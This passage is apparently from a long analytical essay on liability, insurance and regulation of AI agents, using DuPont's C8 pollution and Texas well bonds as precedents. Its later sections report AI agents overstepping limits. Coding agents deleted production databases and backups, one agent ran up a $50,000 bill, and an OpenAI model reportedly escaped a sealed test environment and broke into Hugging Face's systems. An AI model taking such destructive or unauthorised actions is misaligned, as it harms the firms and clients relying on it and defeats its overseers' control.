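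Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out whether this decision was good for shareholders. They converted everything to its value in 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of people nearby (a deliberately low estimate) | $369 million |
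| Penalties and settlements DuPont paid by 2017 | About $100 million |
| Building and running an incinerator | About $19 million |

The incinerator was clearly worth it for society, but it was worth it for DuPont only if the chance of having to pay the $100 million was above 19%. The penalties and settlements came to more than $1.1 billion, but DuPont did not pay the largest, $670 million, until 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, that payment was worth only about $31 million in 1984.

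Nobody knows how likely the executives thought it was that DuPont would have to pay. Shapira and Zingales think the executives put the chance below 19%, because DuPont had to pay only after four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a farming family's case. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails without realizing that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to six diseases. If these events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

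This argument is weaker than it looks, because 6% is the chance that DuPont would have to pay in this particular way. A whistleblower or an independent scientist might have exposed the company instead. Shapira and Zingales also leave out any damage to DuPont's reputation. If that damage was worth another $50 million in 1984, the incinerator would have paid for itself at a probability of about 13%.

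Their evidence about the rest of the industry is more convincing. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so companies had evidently often withheld reports with little risk of punishment.

Polluting was therefore plausibly, but not certainly, the profitable choice. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because a rich, respected company seemed an unlikely offender, so the case shows that such a company can pollute, but not how often companies do.

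### Firms that can leave costs to others

A Supreme Court ruling offers a better test, because it changed who would pay for pollution in some parts of the US but not in others. Under the Superfund law, companies responsible for a toxic site must pay to clean it up, which costs $43 million on average. Sometimes the responsible company is a subsidiary that can't pay. Before 1998, courts in some regions made the parent company pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only in exceptional cases, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader standards, but held that a parent is also liable if it ran the polluting facility itself.

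Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in the regions where parents already had it. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the first group increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Production and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution didn't come from extra output.

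The plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to change their equipment or processes to reduce waste. Plants reported such changes for only about 5% of the chemicals they handled in a given year, so the fall was less than one percentage point.

These results depend on the assumption that pollution in the two sets of regions would have changed in the same way without the ruling. Akey and Appel make this more credible by comparing plants owned by the same parent company and by comparing plants that use the same chemicals. The plants report their own emissions, but they had no obvious reason to start exaggerating them in 1998.

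The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This fits the theory that judgment-proof firms take too little care. It also suggests that parents had been taking cleanup costs into account before the ruling, because otherwise removing their liability would not have changed their behavior.

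Texas changed incentives in the other direction. Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug old wells with cement because unplugged wells can contaminate groundwater, but a small producer could go out of business and leave its wells to the state. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that in 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect 68% of the fines it imposed on producers, mostly because the companies no longer existed.

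A law passed in 2001 made every producer post a bond. Most bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer failed to clean up its site. A $25,000 bond could cover up to 10 wells. Insurers typically charged $250 to $625 a year for a bond of that size, or 1% to 2.5% of its value, but a producer with weak finances or a poor safety record could pay more than $2,500.

Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual license, and they couldn't choose the renewal month. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) therefore compares producers that renewed shortly before the rule took effect with those that renewed shortly after. The comparison assumes that nothing else suddenly changed for producers at that time.

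The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a usual rate of around 10%. According to Boomhower's online appendix, the exit rate among the smallest fifth of firms rose from 16.5% to 28.3% in a year, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. Small producers that stayed in business cut output by about 5%.

Environmental results improved too:

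| Outcome | Change after the bond law |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned unplugged, per lease, by firms leaving the industry | −65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | −25% |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | −69% |

These figures are less reliable than those on exits, because they come from comparing Texas before and after the change. Boomhower checked some of them against neighboring Louisiana, which didn't make the change. The results for abandoned wells were almost the same. For blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, the estimated fall was smaller, at 51%, with a range of uncertainty from about 5% to 97%.

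The fall in blowouts also seems too large to be explained by the bonds' effect on small firms alone. Before the law, the small producers that accounted for a fifth of the state's output had about 40% of its blowouts, so eliminating all of theirs would have cut the total by only about 40%. Either larger firms also became more careful or something else was making drilling safer. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) points out that violations of the water rules fit the theory better, since they fell at small drillers but not at large ones.

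Bonds don't stop companies from selling old wells to weaker firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, covers hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. Wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged within five years if they had changed hands, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that went from large firms to small ones were about 9 points less likely to be plugged than those that large firms kept. Sellers choose which wells to get rid of, so some of these wells might have stayed unplugged even if they hadn't changed hands.

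The size of the bonds probably matters. Plugging one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a $25,000 bond for 10 wells could run out after the first. The University of Michigan's Ford School, where Hausman works, says the guarantees states require are often too low to get wells plugged. Bonds also depend on strong insurers' willingness to sell them. In the declining coal industry, well-funded insurers have left the market, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026).

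### Short horizons

The people who ran DuPont in 1984 had little to fear from a scandal decades later. By 2003, when the media began to cover C8 seriously, 19 of the company's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives involved and found the company's chief medical officer but none of the business executives who had overruled his department. Managers who cared only about their own pay and careers therefore had no reason to build the incinerator. But Shapira and Zingales find that building it wasn't worthwhile even for a shareholder who planned to hold the stock for decades, so short tenure isn't needed to explain the decision.

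Workplace injuries provide more direct evidence of short-term pressure. A company's share price can fall sharply when it misses analysts' profit forecasts. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when its quarterly earnings were one cent below the forecast.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts, because these firms are the most likely to have strained to meet them. According to OHS Insider, US government safety records for 2002 to 2011 showed that about one worker in 24 was injured at such firms, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed or comfortably beat forecasts. With other factors held constant, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. The higher rates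 were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

Caskey and Ozel's comparison isn't randomized, so it assumes that nothing else both lifts profits just over the forecast and raises injuries. A late rush of orders might raise profits and also injuries, because tired staff on overtime have more accidents. But it is less clear why a rush would so often leave profits just above the forecast instead of well above it.

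Even if pressure is the cause, the study doesn't show that these firms' decisions were bad for shareholders. A few more injuries harm workers, but they may cost shareholders less than a missed forecast if the miss wipes out a fifth of their investment.

The temptation to sacrifice safety for short-term results is probably stronger where failures are rare. A company that overworks its warehouse staff may see more injuries within weeks, but a manager who cancels human review of an AI agent to meet this quarter's forecast will almost always face no consequences.

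### Misjudged risk

Older hazards provide much less evidence on whether firms misjudge risks. DuPont knew a good deal about the dangers of the chemical C8. By the early 1960s, its chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981, after learning of birth defects in rats, the company monitored seven pregnant workers who had handled C8, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. DuPont moved women out of the C8 unit but didn't warn the public. Insiders called C8 the company's "number one legal issue."

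Even so, DuPont's memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that long-term, low-level exposure wasn't a health hazard. The memo omitted key findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that DuPont's leaders consciously decided to harm people. In 1991, when the company's scientists asked for funding to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." The executives may well have underestimated the danger, partly because DuPont had good reason not to find out more. A firm can similarly avoid testing an AI agent for failures it would then have to fix or disclose.

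The evidence from the Texas bonds is also ambiguous. A premium turns an occasional loss into a yearly bill, which would affect both a producer that had underestimated its risks and one that planned to leave others to pay for them. The *Bestfoods* ruling is more useful evidence because it gave firms no new information about how dangerous their waste was. The change in pollution must therefore have come from the change in who would pay.

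None of these studies directly tests whether managers misjudged the risk of a disaster, because none compares their estimates of its probability with the true probability.

### Where liability and reputation seem to be enough

Large Texas producers behaved fairly well without bonds. The largest firms accounted for most of the state's oil and gas, but almost all of its abandoned wells belonged to small firms. The bond law barely affected the large firms' exits, output or rule violations. They had plenty of assets for the state to seize, so ordinary liability may have been enough. But their record may be misleadingly good, because large firms could have previously owned some of the wells that small firms abandoned.

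Other research finds that liability works better on firms with assets. Boomhower describes a study by Alberini and Austin (2002) of states with strict liability, under which a polluter pays even if it was not careless. Toxic accidents were less common in those states than in states where victims had to prove negligence, except among the smallest firms. States differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the two studies of legal changes.

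Investors' attention may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Analysts also produce the forecasts that firms strain to meet, but this finding and Caskey and Ozel's could both be right if analysts ask useful questions about safety for most of the year and their forecasts make work less safe only when profits are close to the target. Injury rates may also be lower simply because analysts prefer to follow well-run firms.

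Shapira and Zingales cite research that found companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders rather than people they do business with. They conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain. The chemical C8 instead raised the risk of disease slightly, over decades, for tens of thousands of people who had never heard of it.

An AI agent can cause both kinds of harm. A retailer whose agent wrongly charges 10,000 customers can expect complaints within days, but if the agent leaks customers' data, few of the victims would trace the leak back to the retailer.

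### From older hazards to AI agents

The evidence shows most clearly that firms take less care when they can leave others to pay for the damage, even when they understand the risk. This is not specific to chemicals or oil. The problem may matter more with AI agents, because even a small oil producer needs a well, while a firm with almost no assets can start using an agent for a small monthly fee.

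Precautions may also be harder to sustain with AI agents because they can cost more relative to the operation. DuPont's incinerator would have cost about $1 million a year to protect $100 million to $200 million in annual profits, and the company still didn't build it. In the refund example, human review more than doubles the ordinary cost of using the agent.

Delay should matter less for AI agents. The retailer gains from review only if it expects to lose at least $1.33 million from each $5 million disaster. If it pays either the full amount or nothing, the chance of having to pay must be at least 27%, not far from DuPont's 19%. If payment comes five years later and the retailer discounts future costs at 10% a year, that chance must be at least 43%. After a delay as long as DuPont's, the retailer wouldn't gain from review even if it were certain to pay.

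Such long delays are unlikely with AI agents, because software can record everything an agent does at very little cost. A court could find out in an afternoon which file the agent sent, to whom and when. But the firm usually controls those records, as DuPont controlled its own. One of DuPont's lawyers ran workshops teaching employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8. A firm that fears lawsuits could delete its agent's logs after 30 days, before outsiders learn of a failure and ask for them.

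AI agents can also repeat a mistake much faster than a factory or an oil well can, which weakens the protection that comes from a firm's size. In Boomhower's model, large producers are less likely to be judgment-proof partly because accidents at different wells are independent. Suppose a firm has 100 wells, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million accident, and can pay for five accidents. It will have more than five in only about one year in 2,000, so it expects to pay for almost all the harm it causes.

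Suppose instead that the 100 wells share a fault, so that in 1% of years they all fail together. The expected harm is still $1 million a year, but the firm can pay only $5 million of the $100 million in damage from each disaster. It bears 5% of the expected harm and leaves the other 95% to its victims. An AI agent that makes the same error in every similar case is more like these wells, so a firm that could easily pay for scattered mistakes may be judgment-proof if they all happen at once.

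Many firms may also rely on the same AI model, which should make rare failures easier to study, because the model's developer can learn from one customer's disaster and warn the others. DuPont received warnings from 3M, its supplier of C8. 3M told DuPont in 1981 about the birth defects in rats, and in 1986 it advised the company to burn the waste or take it to a commercial landfill. DuPont did neither at the time, and when 3M decided to stop making C8 in the early 2000s, DuPont began making it itself. A developer's warning would help a retailer that had misjudged its risk, but it might do little to change the behavior of one that expected others to bear the loss.

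A shared model could also fail at hundreds of firms in the same week. That would attract far more attention than pollution in a few towns on the Ohio River, so the public would probably hear about it quickly. It would be harder to decide who should pay, since each firm could blame the developer and the developer could blame how the firm set up its agent.

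## AI agent failures and how insurers price them

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stock brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of Knight's servers but missed the eighth, which then sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Nobody had checked the installation or acted on the 97 error emails that an internal system sent staff before trading opened. Shareholders bore most of the loss, because Knight survived only by selling most of the company to outside investors. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to let an independent consultant review its controls.

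Knight's loss is a good example of a rare severe failure, although the software followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. A second technician could probably have caught the mistake in minutes, though on almost any other day the check would have looked like a waste of time. Public failures by AI agents are more recent and mostly much smaller.

### Four recent cases

Air Canada let a chatbot answer customers' questions but gave it no power over refunds. The chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the information on its own website. The mistake cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, according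 to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The chatbot seems to have been gone from the airline's website by the time the ruling made the news. If 10,000 passengers had received the same wrong answer and won the same amount, the airline would have owed about 8 million dollars.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent working on a routine task deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup whose software runs rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped some clients from doing business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Nine months earlier, a coding agent from another company,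 Replit, had deleted a customer's database.

PocketOS was lucky that Railway kept separate backups for disasters. Railway's chief executive confirmed in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS and its clients bore the disruption. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then widened its policy of delaying deletions, so an agent's mistake can be reversed for a while. Crane also wanted destructive actions to require a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. This would take much less staff time than having a person approve every action.

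An agent can also run up a large bill without deleting anything. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An unnamed financial company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounts and let it change billing records directly. The agent repeatedly tried to fix one corrupted entry, making more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. Churchill recommends a spending ceiling that stops the agent automatically, which would limit the loss as a refund limit does.

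The largest reported business loss of 2026, from two outages of Amazon's shopping site, is also the hardest to attribute. Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in the first outage, on March 2, and 6.3 million more in the second, on March 5, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a recent run of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one incident was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. Amazon blamed that incident on an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

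If Amazon's account is right, the AI only advised and a person decided, so this was hardly a failure of delegation. It isn't clear how many of the lost orders, if any, resulted from the AI-related incident, and some of the shoppers presumably ordered later. For 90 days, Amazon reportedly required extra approvals and documentation for critical code changes. It denied the headline claim that senior engineers had to sign off on juniors' AI-assisted changes.

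### What case reports leave out

These cases show how agents fail and roughly what a failure can cost, but not how often failures happen. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many firms were using such agents. The rate would be nearly one case per 100 firms if 20,000 firms were using them, but about one per 10,000 if 2 million were.

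CSIS cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024. But the share of UK businesses using AI doubled in about a year, so incidents per user may well have fallen.

Most failures probably never become public. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which most firms had had an agent misbehave in a way that affected the business or its customers. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports another in which 74% of large enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. It is hard to judge severity from either figure, since "gone rogue" could describe a rude email and a firm may withdraw an agent because customers dislike it. But the surveys suggest that public cases are a small and unrepresentative selection. The PocketOS failure became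 public because the company's founder posted about it, and the Air Canada case because one passenger went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

Public records can also make a failure look worse than it was. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

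### How an insurer sets a premium

Insurers have to price AI agent failures without being able to count them from case reports. To set a premium, they start with the expected loss and add their expenses, the cost of the capital they need to pay claims in a bad year, and an allowance for the chance that their estimate is wrong.

In the refund example, a retailer whose agent works alone has about a 10% chance each year of a $5 million disaster, so its expected annual loss is about $500,000. Suppose the insurer is 95% confident in that rate but sees a 5% chance that the true rate is ten times higher. The expected loss rises to $725,000 (95% of $500,000 plus 5% of $5 million), so even an insurer that doesn't mind taking risks would need to charge $225,000 more to cover it.

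The cost of capital depends on whether customers' failures happen together. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 such retailers, knows the failure rate exactly, and wants enough money to survive all but the worst 1% of years:

| | Failures are unrelated | All retailers fail together, one year in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $500 million | $500 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | $620 million | $5 billion |
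| Extra capital needed | $120 million | $4.5 billion |
| Cost of that capital per retailer, at 10% a year | $12,000 | $450,000 |
| Premium per retailer before expenses | $512,000 | $950,000 |

The risk to each retailer is the same in both columns, but the premium is almost twice as high in the second. Real customers would fall between the two, since firms that use the same AI model still set it up differently. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives an example of correlated claims from a single firm, whose badly adjusted AI inspection system passes a whole production run of defective goods and causes thousands of identical claims.

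Claims data for AI agents are scarce, and existing data quickly become outdated as models change. The actuary Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents often leave little record of what they did and may behave differently when given the same task twice. Better logs would help fill in the record.

To illustrate the difficulty, CSIS cites losses ranging from Air Canada's $812 to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. These examples overstate the problem somewhat, because an insurer pricing a refund agent wouldn't use all of them as a guide. The copyright case concerned how a developer trained its models, and another case was a fraud in which criminals used fake video to impersonate executives.

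The insurer also needs to know whether the retailer uses human review, which costs the retailer an extra $120,000 a year and cuts expected severe losses by $450,000. An insurer that could verify the review could lower the premium by about $450,000, and the retailer would keep reviewing. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium has to be the same either way, and the retailer saves $120,000 by canceling the review. Economists call this moral hazard. CSIS says the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers don't know how their customers use it.

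### Catastrophe bonds

Some losses may be too large for any insurer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers cover them with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high yearly return. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes toward the damage.

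The contract has to define the disaster that triggers payment. A court award is an accurate trigger but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows fast payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A third option is to pay when industry-wide losses pass a threshold, though this gives each developer less reason to be careful.

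Each year, developers would pay the expected loss plus a multiple of it. AI Frontiers assumes a yearly expected loss of 2% of the cover and a multiple of 4 to 6, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover, or five to seven times the expected loss. Multiples for existing bonds have been about 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood risks. At the assumed rates, five developers paying $10 million a year each could support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover.

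AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of their technology shares, or because they didn't know how large the risk was. A 10% return is consistent with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4, but also with an expected loss of 1% and a multiple of 9. The price of a bond, like an insurance premium, therefore reflects both the size of a risk and investors' uncertainty about it.

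### Exclusions and new policies

Until recently most business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, which insurers call silent coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

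| Form | Type of policy | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as any trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code, so the definition would cover most AI agents. But the forms would matter little in most of the cases above, because a deleted database or a misquoted fare usually falls under cyber or professional liability insurance. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability, which bars claims over "any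 actual or alleged use" of AI.

Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain these exclusions. CSIS cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives an approval rate of 41% for January to April. That rate is lower presumably because most of the other requests were still pending. Regulators had refused under 1%, so they had approved nearly every request they had decided.

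Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use the one it filed. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that the broadest form is beginning to appear on policies. But Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers were still silent on AI in September.

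Professional liability insurers have moved faster. Rosanes reports research by the broker Willis that found that between January 2025 and January 2026, these insurers shifted from not mentioning AI in their policies to either covering it explicitly or adding absolute exclusions. In a 2026 Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

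CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance in which about 80% of the combinations are excluded. The gaps in coverage are less serious than this figure suggests, because a firm needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. Nobody expects a policy for employment disputes to pay for patent infringement, for example.

Several insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re's policy pays out when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers AI errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents for up to $50 million and combines the insurance with audits and its own safety standard (Fortune, 2025). Both limits are high enough to cover the retailer's $5 million loss, but not a loss as large as Knight Capital's.

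Cyber insurance policies also have to define an attacker, which agents make harder. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing for defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed. Also in July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

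### Is the risk large or just hard to measure?

Insurers may be pulling back because they expect large losses or because they can't estimate how large the losses will be. They usually charge a high price for a large risk they understand, rather than refuse to cover it. If they knew that the refund agent would cause losses of $500,000 a year on average, at least one insurer would presumably offer cover for somewhat more than that.

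Insurers' coverage choices suggest that the main problem is measuring the risk. CSIS notes that Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and that AXA XL's policy covers companies that run their own AI models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market, the organizers acknowledged that most answers were based on opinion instead of data. One exception is Testudo, a startup that covers firms using other companies' AI and promises no invasive audits, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

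Insurers also appear to fear the size of the losses. OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. An executive at the broker Aon said that insurers can't afford one developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026) likewise concludes that insurers lack reliable data and worry about extremely high costs.

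Two other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Insurers filed about 40% of their AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a loss exceeds another policy's limit. Those policies also account for about 40% of all exclusions in Big "I"'s figures, so the AI share is weak evidence that insurers worry most about very large AI losses. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but many concern copyright, patents and privacy, which have little to do with letting an agent make decisions.

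A third explanation may account for much of the pullback. Insurers priced older policies without AI in mind, so customers get silent coverage of AI for free. Excluding AI lets insurers sell AI coverage separately, as they did with cyber risks, and they would have reason to do this even if the risk were modest. Lam also argues that exclusions let an insurer accept a customer's other risks when it might otherwise refuse the customer altogether.

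*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC that the research organization GovAI also carries, argues that insurers have largely not priced their exposure to agents, that incidents are becoming more severe, and that reliance on a few AI developers could make losses correlated. According to Rosanes, it estimates that more than 90% of this exposure is in policies never designed for agents and describes a scenario with $100 billion of direct losses. Critics say AIUC has a commercial interest in such warnings. Despite its warnings, the report expects coverage limits in the billions to be achievable by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards.

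Insurers seem to exclude ordinary failures at a single firm more because the risk is hard to measure than because it is high. For a failure of a widely used model, these two reasons are hard to separate. If the $100 billion scenario has a 0.1% chance in a given year, the expected annual loss is $100 million, but at 2% it is $2 billion. Existing records can't show which estimate is closer. Exclusions are therefore weak evidence that agents are dangerous, and they give no reason to think agents are safe.

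### Firms that use agents without cover

A firm can lose its insurance cover for AI risks without noticing. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reports that brokers are urging clients to check whether their policies still cover these risks. When a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, known as silent coverage, a retailer's premium doesn't change if it lets an agent decide without human review, so the insurer takes on some of the extra risk without charging for it. An exclusion returns that risk to the retailer. If the retailer knows about the exclusion and has enough money to pay for a disaster, it has a stronger reason to keep human review. A small firm that can lose at most $1 million has much less reason to change its behavior, but the people it harms lose a source of compensation.

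If the risk of agent failures is large, uninsured firms are taking on an expected loss that their accounts don't show. If insurers can't measure the risk, these firms have no insurer's price to check their own estimates against. A firm may know better than an insurer how it uses its agent, but it should probably be less confident in a low estimate of its risk when insurers, who specialize in rare losses, won't estimate it.

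Going without insurance can still be sensible. A company rich enough to absorb a $5 million loss would waste money by paying several times the expected loss to insure against it. A firm may also need little insurance if its agent can do only limited damage, for example because it has a spending limit.

Firms may not be able to recover much of a loss from the AI developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other developers have similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If all of the retailer's 40 cents per refund went to the developer, the retailer could recover at most $40,000 of a $5 million loss.

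CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure, so exclusions will slow the use of AI. That is plausible where customers demand proof of insurance, but firms have adopted agents quickly while it was unclear what their insurance covered. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. An extra 10% on a $20,000 policy is $2,000, while the retailer's expected loss from severe failures is $50,000 a year even with human review. Many firms that want this insurance may therefore not be willing to pay what it costs.

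## How far autonomy would spread without new regulation

This section assumes that no government adopts further rules specifically for AI. Contract, negligence and product liability law and industry-specific rules stay as they are, and laws already passed take effect on schedule. Firms then choose how much authority to give agents, within limits that vary a good deal by industry and country.

### What the law already requires

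Britain's financial regulators have so far taken roughly this approach. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review recommends no AI-specific regulation but expects existing rules to come under pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* gives the example of the rules that make senior managers personally accountable. These should still work when the AI's user is an operator, collaborator or consultant (three of the roles in Feng and colleagues' scheme), but more autonomous AI is also more opaque, which makes it harder to hold a manager responsible.

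The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, then set out its expectations for agents. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied the AI. They should understand how much autonomy the AI has, what risks it creates and how to control them. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) summarizes separate FCA guidance for consumers, which mentions approving each transaction or letting an agent act within preset limits. The FCA's expectations for firms seem to let each firm decide which of its own decisions need a person.

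Some older rules restrict agents more than this guidance does. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the security checks on online payments are based on the assumption that a person starts each payment, so they work poorly for agents. In March the FCA said it would consider whether agents' payments need new or different rules, according to Payment Expert (2026). If the FCA relaxed those checks, new regulation would increase agents' autonomy.

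The European Union has broader rules but has postponed the ones most relevant here. Its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for standalone systems. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the duties will apply to AI embedded in products from August 2, 2028, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The European Commission also lists activity logs among the requirements, which would make it easier to find out what an agent did.

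The EU's AI Act generally treats AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not an agent that issues refunds. Even high-risk systems can usually act without a person approving each decision, as long as someone can intervene. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts research and development on AI systems before their release. AI companies therefore remain largely free to decide how much of that work their agents direct.

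The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property or the destruction of data they don't use for work. The directive would not have covered PocketOS, the startup whose database an agent deleted, or a shopper whose refund an agent wrongly refused.

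### Speed and extent

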